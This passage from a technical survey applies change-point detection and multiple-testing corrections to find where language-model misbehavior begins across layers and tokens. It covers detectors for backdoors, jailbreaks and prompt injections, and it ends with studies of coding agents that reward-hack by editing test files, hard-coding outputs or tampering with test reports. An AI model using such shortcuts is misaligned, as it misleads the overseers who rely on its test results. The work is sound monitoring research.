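As a result, several guarantees no longer hold. The average run length assumes a long stretch of baseline observations, but the sequence ends after a few dozen layers. Lorden's bound applies in the limit where false alarms become very rare, and such a short sequence can't approach that limit. The rank-based confidence sets of Saha and Ramdas also fail, because scores from layers that behave differently are not exchangeable. Detection delay matters less too, since finding a layer is in effect an offline problem.

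Ville's inequality still holds in principle when the baseline differs at every layer. The likelihood ratio must use the correct distribution for each layer's score given the scores at earlier layers, and those distributions are hard to find.

### Replacing the baseline with normal runs

Layers are easy to match between responses because every run of the same model uses the same ones, whereas the stages of a solution are hard to match. Researchers can therefore collect a set of normal runs and estimate a separate baseline for each layer.

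Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, do this with 200 clean prompts. They look for backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training), jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model is asked to process). The method reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and has four steps:

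1. Compute each layer's update, δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ.
2. Subtract the average update at that layer in the clean runs, divide each dimension by its standard deviation, and take the length of the result as the layer's score.
3. Standardize the score using the mean and standard deviation of that layer's clean scores, so that all layers share one scale.
4. Combine the standardized scores z into D = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), where Σ is the estimated covariance between layers.

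The last step adjusts for correlation between layers. Suppose two layers each score 2 standard deviations above normal. If they are independent, D is 2.8. If their correlation is 0.9, D is only 2.1, because the second score adds little information. But if one layer scores 2 above normal and the other 2 below, the same correlation makes D 8.9, because the two scores rarely move so far in opposite directions.

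The threshold is the 90th percentile of D on clean prompts, with each prompt scored against a covariance estimate from the other 199. This should give a false-alarm rate of about 10% on similar prompts. In the backdoor tests, the average false-alarm rate was between 12.5% and 15.7%, depending on the model. On two of the four models, the detector missed fewer than 1% of backdoor attacks.

The method failed on two of the 56 backdoored models, where about 77% of attacks got through. Min and colleagues leave both out of their main averages. They explain that training had corrupted these models so that even clean prompts produced backdoor-like outputs. The reference runs therefore contained the misbehavior.

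D shows that something is unusual but not at which layer, though the separate layer scores give some indication. The anomalies were largest in early layers for jailbreaks, in middle layers for prompt injections, and in the later half of the layers for backdoors, at a depth that varied between models. Min and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

*TMT* (2026), which detects backdoors in models that control robots, comes closer to the conditional distributions the theory requires. It trains a network on normal runs to predict each layer's update from the layer's input. After a confirmed attack, it compares each layer's prediction error with the errors in normal runs, so an update counts as unusual only if the layer's input doesn't explain it.

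Normal runs can provide a false-alarm limit but not a confidence set for the onset layer, because they don't show how the scores look after a change.

### Probes, the output head and differences between layers

A probe at every layer is the most flexible signal. Each layer needs its own probe because the direction that represents a property changes with depth. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) compared the directions that best separated examples of a concept, such as negation or credibility, at a shallow and a deep layer of the same model. The average cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts. The output of a probe trained on one layer could therefore change at another layer simply because the direction had rotated.

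The logit lens applies the model's output head, the final step that turns the top layer's vector into token probabilities, to earlier layers. It needs no additional training and shows which token the model would favor if it stopped at a given layer. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) used it on a question that a 32-layer model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. The two runs looked similarly uncertain until layer 25, where the correct run gave the token "9", the start of the answer 9.8, a probability of 22.2%. The other run gave it 0.3% and favored "both". The method works less well for properties that don't correspond to a particular word, such as credibility or an intention to refuse.

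A third signal is the difference between successive layers, which removes whatever the stream already contained. If a property appears at layer 12 and stays, a probe's score rises at layer 12 and remains high, so CUSUM suits the score. The difference is large only at layer 12, so a Shewhart chart is a better fit. Like differencing, Fan and colleagues' adjustment for correlated scores concentrates the evidence at the layer where the change occurs.

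Removing the effect of vector size still takes a separate step. Badu's hallucination detector normalizes each layer's vector, then measures the angle between the vectors of neighboring layers rather than the distance.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* tests how much useful information remains after taking differences between layers. Llama-3.1-8B read multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, each paired with each possible answer, and a detector had to give the correct answer the highest score. A linear probe on one middle layer succeeded on 68.6% of questions, compared with 62.2% for a recurrent network that read the differences between layers at every token. The state evidently held useful information that the recurrent network didn't use.

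Some of the information in the probe's input was about the answers' wording rather than their correctness. A regression on that input explained 8.6% of the variation in wording, compared with 0.7% for a regression on the difference reader's output. When the researchers trained both detectors on ARC-Challenge and tested them on seven other benchmarks, the probe's lead shrank to 0.9 points. With each of the five other training sets, the difference reader beat the probe on unseen benchmarks by 3 to 13 points.

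In principle, differencing removes only the starting vector, which depends on the token alone. Adding up the differences recovers the rest of each layer's state. The gap on ARC-Challenge therefore reflects what the recurrent network learned to keep as well as what subtraction removed. Giving the detector a compressed version of the state alongside the differences raised its accuracy to 74.2% on ARC-Challenge and 75.2% on the unseen benchmarks.

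### An onset layer for harmful prompts

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, define an onset layer explicitly. For each layer, they find the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, allowing for variation within each group. The score p_ℓ is the cosine similarity between this direction and the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The onset layer is

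the smallest ℓ for which p_ℓ > τ₉₀,

where τ₉₀ is the 90th percentile of the scores in the training data. This is the first-crossing rule applied to depth, with the same risk of crossing too early. The onset also belongs to the prompt rather than to any misbehavior, since a model can recognize a harmful request and refuse it.

They trained the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and tested it on eight benchmarks with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In harmful prompts, the score typically started near zero and rose steadily through the stack, while in harmless ones it stayed flat or fluctuated. Ignoring the size of the hidden states helped, raising F1 on Llama-3.1-8B from 84.5 or 85.1, depending on the comparison, to 86.3. (F1 here is a score out of 100, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes.)

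A small classifier uses the onset layer as one of its seven features. The table shows what this feature adds for OLMo2-7B, the model with the best results.

| Features | Average F1 | F1 on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer score only | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| Best single layer | 88.5 | 96.5 |
| All features, after removing the onset layer | 88.4 | 97.1 |
| Features added one by one, before adding the onset | 89.1 | 97.9 |
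| All seven features | 89.3 | 98.4 |

The gain over the final layer is 1.5 points, but choosing a better single layer would provide about half of that. The onset layer's own contribution is uncertain. Removing it from the full set loses 0.9 points and adding it last gains 0.2, although the two versions without it should be nearly the same. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, the corresponding figures are 1.3 and 0.5.

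The average onset layer in Llama-3.1-8B was 7.4 for jailbreaks, 14.2 for direct harmful requests and 19.4 for social stereotypes. Jailbreaks thus crossed the threshold about seven layers before direct requests, which is surprising if, as Mohammad and Bayazıt argue, jailbreaks conceal their intent and reveal it gradually. The early onset may instead reflect the unusual style of jailbreak prompts. Min and colleagues similarly suggest that their own early anomalies come from unusual token patterns.

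Moving the threshold anywhere between the 70th and 95th percentiles changed F1 by at most 0.9 points, so the classifier's performance doesn't depend much on the threshold. The onset layer may still shift with the threshold, and its stability matters more for locating a change.

### Where a property is readable and where it acts

A probe can detect a property at a layer where changing that property would not affect the output. To find the layers that cause a behavior, researchers have to remove or replace part of the computation and observe the output.

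The layer where a probe reads a property best can be far from the layer where changing that property most affects behavior. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a user's expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, but altering it there had no effect on the model's behavior. The effect began near layer 36. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, while interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. A change point method applied to that probe's accuracy would find no onset.

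Even within one layer, a probe may rely on information that the model doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed the activations of Gemma-2-9B into separate features. The features most important to a truth probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that most influenced the output. Removing features in both groups changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe.

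Mohammad and Bayazıt also tested causation, using 200 jailbreak prompts that the models would normally refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the harm direction at the layer where the score rose fastest, typically between layers 14 and 18, reduced refusals from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing it at layer 4 or 30 reduced them only to 89.0% or 88.0%, respectively. The direction therefore affects behavior at layers well after the average jailbreak onset, layer 7.4. They didn't intervene at the onset layer, so the effect of removing the direction there is unknown.

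### A model that ignores its image

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) examine this gap in more detail in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. They showed models pairs of images that differed in one detail, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited one with three, and asked how many legs the animal had. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers, answered correctly for 138 of 197 normal images but only six of the edited ones, for which it usually gave the familiar count.

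Probes often recovered the correct count from a middle layer even when the model gave the familiar answer for an edited image. In 49.8% of these cases, a probe on at least one middle layer assigned the correct count a probability above 50%.

To find where this information affected the answer, Zhou and colleagues ran the model on the normal image and replaced the last prompt token's state at one layer with the state from the edited image. They measured the output's shift toward the edited count as the change in the difference between the two counts' logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities). Replacing the state had little effect through the middle of the stack. At layer 27, the average effect was 0.067 when they replaced the state before the attention step and 0.227 when they replaced it afterward. The feedforward network that follows added no measurable effect.

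Replacing the final state reproduces the edited image's output, so the effect at the top of the stack, 0.301, is the full difference between the two runs. One attention step therefore accounts for about half of that difference. The full difference is small, since it multiplies the odds of the edited count against the familiar one by only about 1.35.

The lower layers may still matter despite the jump. The experiment replaced the state of only one token and left the image's tokens unchanged, so attention at later layers could still bring in information from the normal image and offset an early replacement. Layer 27 may be where the last token collects the decisive information, after lower layers have processed it at other token positions.

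Zhou and colleagues ran the replacement experiment only on this model. In two other models, changes in what a probe could read also became closely related to changes in the output only in the later layers, starting 59% of the way up one model and 77% of the way up the other. The layer found in one model is therefore a poor guide to the corresponding layer in another.

### Whether one change point is enough

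A single change point fits the replacement results fairly well, with small effects below layer 27 and much larger ones above it. A replaced state contains everything that earlier layers wrote to it, so the effect can build up and then persist, much like a lasting change in a time series.

Testing each layer's contribution separately can give different results. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B that saves computation by skipping some of layers 17 to 32 for some tokens. FlexiDepth gives more harmful responses than the original model. Li and Harris restored one layer at a time while the model processed the prompt, leaving its other skipping decisions unchanged.

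| Restored layer | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| 18 | 21.9% |
| 20 | 21.9% |
| 23 | 46.9% |
| 32 | 50.0% |

All these percentages are multiples of 1/32, so the test may have used as few as 32 prompts. If it used 32, there was one fewer harmful response at layer 23 and nine fewer at each of layers 18 and 20.

A probe at layer 16, below every layer that FlexiDepth can skip, separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946, so recognizing the danger was not the main problem. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 received a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 classified them as dangerous. In one example, skipping only layer 21 made the model comply with a request for a fake news report that it had otherwise refused.

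The wider results don't fit a single change between layers 20 and 23, although the four restored layers in the table do. Li and Harris found that restoring some layers made responses more harmful, so the effect doesn't simply switch off at one depth. The effects of layers 18 and 20 must also overlap, because two separate reductions of 28.1 points would total more than the original 50.0%. Restoring layer 18 only while the model was writing its answer made no difference. A list of each layer's effect, measured separately for reading and writing, would therefore be more informative than one onset layer.

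Readability often has more than one peak too. Across 35 models and seven concepts, Henry found an average of 2.20 regions per concept where examples became easier to separate. This number depends on the minimum height a peak must reach to be counted. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, lowering that minimum from 10% to 0.5% of the highest peak raised the total for the seven concepts from seven regions to ten. At the lower minimum, credibility had a small peak at layer 9 and a much larger one at layer 45, so a method that returns only one layer would miss one of them.

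## Testing many layers and tokens at once

Anyone who tests enough layers will find one that looks abnormal. Suppose a detector checks 32 layers, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on a sound response. If the layers are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 27.5%.

Testing every token as well as every layer produces more false alarms. A 120-token response has 3,840 combinations of token and layer, so a test with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 38 of them even if nothing was wrong.

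Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity, because their analysis didn't correct for the number of locations it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, an older language model, with randomized weights. Correlation analysis and probing both produced "significant" explanations of how this network classified a text's sentiment. Correcting for multiple tests removes that result, but not effects that are well above chance and still no larger than those in a randomized network. Researchers therefore also need a randomized network for comparison.

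### A false alarm and a wrong layer

A detector that watches many layers can declare a change when there is none, or name the wrong layer when there is one. Chen, Moushegian and colleagues (2025), in *Score-Based Quickest Change Detection and Fault Identification for Multi-Stream Signals*, set a separate limit for each error. They consider independent streams of data, one of which changes. If T is the time of the alarm, D the stream the detector names and j the stream that changed, they require

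E[T] ≥ 1/α when no stream changes,

P(D ≠ j | no alarm before the change) ≤ β.

Their detector runs a CUSUM-like statistic on each stream and names the first one to cross the threshold.

Choosing the first layer to cross the threshold can easily give the wrong layer in a transformer, because the residual stream carries a change at one layer into later layers. Suppose a probe's scores shift at layer 12 and at every layer above it. An alarm at layer 20 is correct, since the scores there have changed, but the change began at layer 12. If the detector's statistic grows by 0.5 nats per token at layer 12 and by 1 nat per token at layer 20, it reaches a threshold of 8 nats after about 16 tokens at layer 12 and after about 8 at layer 20. Corrections for multiple tests don't solve this problem, because they limit how many unaffected layers the detector flags, and layer 20 is affected.

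### Four corrections

Each correction can start from a p-value for each layer, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing changed at that layer.

Bonferroni's correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 32 layers and a 5% limit, a layer is flagged if its p-value is at most 0.05/32 ≈ 0.0016. This controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of flagging at least one unaffected layer, regardless of how the layers depend on each other. The number of tests must include every test that could have produced the finding. Zhou and colleagues, for example, corrected their layer-27 result over nine tests.

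Holm's correction sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. It controls the same error rate as Bonferroni and never finds fewer layers, so it is the better choice for a finished set of responses.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of the named layers that are unaffected. It finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × r/32, then names the r layers with the smallest p-values. The usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have a particular form of positive dependence.

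In this invented example, the other 27 layers have p-values above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.00156 | 0.00156 | 0.00156 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.00156 | 0.00161 | 0.00313 |
| 3 | 0.0050 | 0.00156 | 0.00167 | 0.00469 |
| 4 | 0.0060 | 0.00156 | 0.00172 | 0.00625 |
| 5 | 0.0200 | 0.00156 | 0.00179 | 0.00781 |

Bonferroni selects one layer, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg four. The third layer misses its Benjamini-Hochberg limit but is still selected because the fourth layer meets its limit. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for layers to study further, where a few false positives do little harm. Holm is safer for claiming that a particular layer is responsible.

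Layers in a residual stream are strongly correlated, and a permutation test on the largest statistic takes this into account, unlike the three methods above. Suppose researchers have 50 sound responses and 50 bad ones, and calculate a t statistic for the difference between the two groups at each of 32 layers. They then shuffle the labels among the responses, recalculate all 32 statistics and record only the largest. After a few thousand shuffles, a layer's difference is significant if its original statistic exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

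Shuffling keeps each response's scores from all 32 layers together, which preserves the correlation between layers. If every layer had identical scores, the largest statistic would equal each individual one, so the correction would not make the threshold stricter, while Bonferroni would still divide the significance threshold by 32. The same test can cover tokens if the researchers shuffle whole responses. It assumes that the labels would be interchangeable if misbehavior made no difference to the scores. If the bad responses come from harder problems, a layer can pass the test because its scores reflect difficulty.

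### The price in detection delay

A live monitor pays for the extra layers in tokens. Imagine a gambler who, at every token, stakes a new $1 on each of L layers and leaves all earlier winnings in play. Each bet pays out according to the layer's likelihood ratio, so on baseline text the bets are fair. If the first alarm comes at token T, the bets are then worth at most L × E[T] on average. A CUSUM alarm at threshold h means that one of them is worth at least e^h. Therefore

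E[T] ≥ e^h / L,

and to guarantee an average run length of γ, the threshold has to be

h = ln γ + ln L.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*. The layers can depend on each other, but each layer's bets must remain fair given the earlier scores from all layers.

Testing 32 layers at once requires ln 32 ≈ 3.5 nats of extra evidence. At the 0.78 nats per token that Itkin's recurrent detector achieved, this takes 4.4 more tokens. With a run length of 100, the expected delay rises from 5.9 to 10.3 tokens, nearly the length of an average hallucinated passage.

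The extra evidence required can differ between layers. The gambler could divide half of the stakes evenly among eight middle layers and the other half evenly among the remaining 24. The eight middle layers would then each need an extra ln 16 ≈ 2.8 nats and the others ln 48 ≈ 3.9, and the guaranteed run length would stay the same.

### Errors at the first alarm

A long average run length doesn't make the first alarm trustworthy. If no stream ever changes, a detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm, and every stream it flags will be a false discovery. As Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out, the false discovery rate is then 100%, even if the alarm takes 10,000 observations on average.

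Applying Benjamini-Hochberg at every token doesn't solve this. Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, control the false discovery rate across many CUSUM charts at each fixed time. When Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated this method on 100 unchanging streams, about 5% of runs had a false report at any given time they checked. But 91% of runs had at least one false report within 400 observations, and this is the relevant figure for a monitor that stops a response at its first alarm.

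Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead limit the error divided by the expected monitoring time, which they call error over patience. If a response has at most H tokens and the permitted error is q, the threshold for each of L layers becomes

ln(L × H / q).

For 32 layers, 120 tokens and a 5% error, this is 11.2 nats, or about 14 tokens at 0.78 nats per token.

A version based on Benjamini-Hochberg divides the required evidence by r when r streams meet that lower threshold at the same time. The table shows a simulation with 100 independent streams, in which the means of some streams rise by half a standard deviation. Delay is the average number of observations before the detector flags 80% of the changed streams.

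| Correction for the number of streams | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changes | Delay, 10 streams change | Delay, 50 streams change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| Bonferroni | 3.1% | 103.8 | 112.0 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 3.1% | 84.7 | 76.9 |

The ln L formula explains most of the delay that Bonferroni adds here. At 0.125 nats per observation, the extra ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats should take 37 observations to accumulate, and the measured added delay was 42 to 44 observations. Benjamini-Hochberg removes most of this delay when half of the streams change. It could do the same when a change affects most of the layers above its onset, but it would then flag many layers, and the onset layer might not be among them yet.

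### The largest CUSUM or the sum

Another way to watch many streams is to add up their CUSUM values, as proposed in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* (Mei, 2010). The sum can reach its threshold even when no single stream provides enough evidence for an alarm.

*Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (Xie and Siegmund, 2013) compares several rules on 100 independent streams, with each rule having an average run length of about 5,000. The changed streams rise by one standard deviation, and the table gives the average detection delay, measured in observations.

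| Streams that change | Largest statistic | Mei's sum | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The largest statistic works best when one stream changes, and the sum overtakes it when somewhere between five and ten change. When only one stream changes, the sum also includes the ordinary fluctuations of the other 99, so it needs a threshold of 88.5 nats. The comparison slightly favors the sum, which is given the size of the shift, while the rule based on the largest statistic has to estimate it. In a later simulation by Dandapanthula and Ramdas, both rules were given the size. When 25 of 50 streams changed by 0.4 standard deviations, the sum took 8 observations and the largest CUSUM took 27. When five streams changed, the sum took 37 and the largest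 CUSUM took 44.

The mixture is a compromise. It assumes that a share p₀ of the streams will change, and a stream with accumulated evidence ℓ contributes

ln(1 − p₀ + p₀e^ℓ).

With p₀ = 0.1, as in the table, a stream with 1 nat of evidence adds only 0.16 to the total, while a stream with 5 nats adds 2.8. This reduces the noise from unaffected streams. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (Liu, Zhang and Mei, 2016) gets a similar effect by ignoring streams below a cutoff and summing the rest. However, *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) proves that when the share of changed streams falls within a certain range of small values, even the best possible detection delay grows with the logarithm of the number of streams.

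A change that starts at layer 12 of a 32-layer model and persists would affect 21 layers, which seems to favor the sum, but these simulations use independent streams. If all 32 layers had identical scores, their sum would be 32 times a single CUSUM and would need 32 times the threshold, so summing would have no benefit. Real layers fall between these two cases, so the threshold for the sum should be set using clean responses. A monitor could use the sum to raise the alarm and then examine the layers separately, but the alarm alone wouldn't show which layer changed.

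### A corrected sweep of 32 layers

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows how much these corrections can change a real result. The study searches Mistral-7B's 32 layers for those at which a survey respondent's demographic identity influences the answers the model predicts. This search poses the same statistical problem as looking for the layer where misbehavior begins, although the influence it looks for isn't misbehavior.

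Robbani described a respondent from one group to the model, then replaced the outputs of all the attention heads in one layer with those from a description of another group. Robbani replaced them only at the tokens that state the respondent's identity. If the layer matters, the predicted answers should move toward the second group's real survey answers. Robbani repeated this at every layer for six combinations of attributes, each with 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair, and used a t statistic to compare each layer's effect with that of a randomly chosen layer.

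The 240 results for each combination are not independent, because the 20 questions about each pair share that pair's peculiarities. Robbani therefore averaged the results within each pair, leaving 12 averages. If a layer has no more effect than the control, each average is as likely to be positive as negative. The test flips the signs of the averages in all 2¹² = 4,096 possible ways, applies the same flips to all 32 layers, and records the largest t statistic each time.

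| Attributes | Corrected p-value, 240 separate results | Corrected p-value, 12 pair averages |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 0.0005 | 0.066 |
| Race and religion | 0.0005 | 0.122 |
| Age and party | 0.015 | 0.266 |
| Religion and party | 0.036 | 0.210 |
| Education and income | 0.143 | 0.822 |
| Race and party | 0.177 | 0.524 |

Four combinations are significant at the 5% level when the test treats the results as independent, but none are when it uses pairs, so correcting for the 32 layers was not enough on its own.

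The best layer for race and ideology was layer 11. Robbani had already picked it out in a separate analysis of where the model's internal arrangement of groups matched the survey, so testing it alone was legitimate. That test gave a p-value of 0.0020, below the Bonferroni limit of 0.0042 for the 12 tests of layers chosen this way. Searching all 32 layers raised the p-value for the same effect to 0.066, about 33 times as high. Bonferroni would have multiplied the original p-value by 32, so preserving the correlation between layers gave no advantage here.

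The layer with the largest average effect was often not the one with the strongest evidence. For race and religion, layer 7 moved the predictions by 0.0030 and layer 10 by 0.0026, but neither passed the correction for multiple tests. Layer 1 passed with an effect of only 0.0010 because it was more consistent. For religion and party, layers 11 and 12 had the largest effects, but layer 8 passed. For education and income, which had the largest effect in the study, no layer passed. By Robbani's count, ranking layers by average effect would have produced a wrong localization in all three cases. But layers 1 and 8 passed only when the 240 results were treated as independent, so the evidence for them is weak too.

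Robbani cautions that layer 1's p-value of 0.016 for race and religion, from a later single-layer test, is too optimistic. The layer had first stood out in the same data, during an initial sweep of three combinations that included race and religion. In the three combinations that Robbani added afterward, layer 1 had p-values of 0.033, 0.12 and 0.77, all above the limit of 0.0042.

### Choosing layers before the test

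The safest approach is to choose the layer before looking at the test data, as Robbani did with layer 11. Researchers without a candidate layer can use one set of responses to choose a layer and another to test it.

Selecting and scoring an attention head on the same data can greatly inflate its score. Robbani searched 1,024 heads for the one whose internal arrangement of groups best matched a survey. For race and religion, the best head had a correlation of 0.45 with the survey, but only 0.21 to 0.32 when Robbani selected and scored heads on different data. For age and party, the correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63.

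Repeating the random split shows whether the choice of head is stable. For religion and party, the same head was chosen in 87 of 200 splits. For race and religion, no head was chosen in more than 22, so naming a single head would mean little.

All tokens from one response, and all responses to one problem, must go on the same side of the split, or the second set isn't an independent test. Adding more responses helps more than adding more tokens per response, just as Robbani's study needed more pairs of groups rather than more questions about each pair.

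A live monitor that watches one layer, chosen using past responses, avoids the extra 3.5 nats of evidence needed to watch all 32, but it can miss a change that appears only at other layers. Watching four well-chosen layers would require ln 4 ≈ 1.4 extra nats, or about 1.8 more tokens at Itkin's rate.

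## Detecting reward hacking while the model writes

A coding agent may spend hundreds of tokens planning and writing a shortcut, so a detector should be able to accumulate more evidence than it could from a hallucinated passage of about 11 tokens. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reports 76,296 labeled hacking tokens in 278 hacked responses, or about 274 per response. A score that provided only 0.05 nats per token would reach a threshold of ln 100 after about 92 tokens, well before the end of a hack of that length.

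The 2026 studies that monitor for reward hacking during generation have mainly measured how well their monitors classify finished responses. None reports a detection delay at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### Attempts and successful exploits

Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tried to solve programming problems. The model had up to three turns per problem, and after each one the software ran its code and returned the test results. In one version of the task, the model could rewrite the test file as well as its solution. In the other, the tests were read-only, but the model could still print the expected outputs of the visible examples.

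Jiang and colleagues wrote prompts that permit shortcuts by telling the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary". With read-only tests, the model took a shortcut in about 22% of runs with these prompts and 0.9% with a neutral one. Removing the phrase made little difference when the model could edit the tests, and it still took a shortcut in 19.5% of runs. In that setting, being able to edit the tests seems to matter more than the wording of the prompt.

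Jiang and colleagues used a language model judge to examine the final files and derived two labels from its verdicts. A run counts as an attempt if the files show test tampering, hard-coded outputs, special cases for the visible inputs or another way around the evaluation. It counts as a successful exploit only if the code also passes the visible tests and fails a hidden set. An agent that deletes one failing test but still fails another has therefore made an attempt but not a successful exploit. A human annotator who checked 305 runs agreed with the attempt labels on 97% of them.

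Detectors trained only on successful exploits were poor at recognizing exploit attempts. With editable tests, seven such detectors had AUCs between 0.133 and 0.650 at ranking attempts above honest runs on the same problem. An AUC of 0.133 means the honest run got the higher score in about 87% of comparisons. When trained on attempts, the same seven detectors had AUCs between 0.946 and 0.998.

Much of this comes from the training labels. Among the training runs with editable tests, 11,003 contained a shortcut, but only 294 of those shortcuts succeeded, so the success labels marked more than 10,700 shortcuts as negative examples. A detector trained on 294 attempts from the same problems reached 0.94, compared with 0.44 for one trained on the 294 successes, so the small number of positives doesn't explain the gap. Removing the failed shortcuts from the negative examples raised the 0.44 only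 to 0.51, so the wrong negatives don't fully explain it either. With read-only tests, where about 80% of shortcuts succeed, the choice of label mattered much less.

Success is also a poor basis for marking the onset of reward hacking, because it depends on test results that don't exist until the code has run. In longer runs, the first success can come well after the first attempt. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent runs, with the median first attempt 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%. In a 100-step run with those medians, an alarm at step 65 would be five steps late if the onset is the first attempt, but 11 steps early if it is the first success. Eighty of the hacked runs contained more than one independent exploit, so a single onset wouldn't fully describe them.

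Counting attempts as reward hacking moves the onset even earlier. *Incident-Arena* (2026) grades attempts, exploits and successful exploits separately, and counts probing for solution files as an attempt. Detectors can react to such preparation. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) deleted each action from a run and measured how much the detector's score changed. In hacked runs, about 54% of the total change came from the first 20% of the run, and the agents typically inspected the test code before exploiting it. Honest programmers also read test code, so an alarm at that point could be an early warning or a false alarm.

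### Scores on an unfinished turn

For live monitoring, Jiang and colleagues chose a score that averages the eight highest token values so far in the final turn. They adapted it from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which uses a maximum so that a long harmless text doesn't dilute a short harmful stretch. If eight of 600 tokens have a value of 5 and the rest have 0, the top eight average 5, while all 600 average about 0.07.

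A new token can raise this score but never lower it, so a turn that crosses the threshold stays above it. Checking after every token therefore causes no more false alarms than checking only at the end. With a threshold set for false alarms in 1% of honest turns, the score caught 92% of shortcuts in completed turns overall and 71% of those with editable tests. But unlike CUSUM, the score never resets, so eight high tokens scattered across a turn count as much as eight in a row. It also doesn't estimate where the shortcut began.

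The table shows the AUC when the monitor sees only the opening part of the final turn.

| Share of the final turn visible | All runs | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 90% | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |

At 75%, the score beat the 0.902 reached by a probe that reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it responded truthfully. With editable tests, the average run was already 52% complete at the 10% point, and activations in the final turn can reflect shortcuts from earlier turns, so the high AUC at that point is not evidence of a fast reaction.

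Jiang and colleagues state that these results measure when detection happens relative to the end of the turn, not how far in advance of a shortcut it happens. A high score at the 75% mark is a late detection if the shortcut begins 20% of the way through the turn, but a forecast if it begins at 80%.

The AUC also makes early detection look easier than it is. If the scores with and without shortcuts followed bell curves with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.949 would catch only about half of the shortcuts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

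Catching a shortcut before the turn ends may not matter much for preventing harm in this setting, because the software runs the code only after the turn ends and a monitor can still block it then. An earlier alarm would save at most 600 tokens of writing. Waiting also lets the monitor use the finished files, and a simple classifier using 22 features of them reached an AUC of 0.985. Adding the activation scores raised the AUC to 0.997 and the share of shortcuts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from about 75% to 99%. The activations are available before the files are finished, but how early a shortcut can be detected from them cannot be determined without onset labels.

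A score that works well on one task may also work less well on others. Jiang and colleagues applied their detectors unchanged to programming tasks without a test file, using text written by another model. The AUC fell to 0.634 when the score was the average of the eight highest values, while a version that learned how much to weight each token reached 0.917.

### A monitor trained before the hacking starts

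Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether developers can prepare a monitor before a model learns to cheat. Their programming environment has three flaws that let a model pass without solving the problem. The model can return an object that counts as equal to any answer, end the program before the tests finish, or alter the test report. The prompt describes all three flaws and tells the model not to use them. The base model, GPT-OSS-20B, used them in only five of 1,995 responses. After reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests, automatic checks flagged 970 responses to the same prompts.

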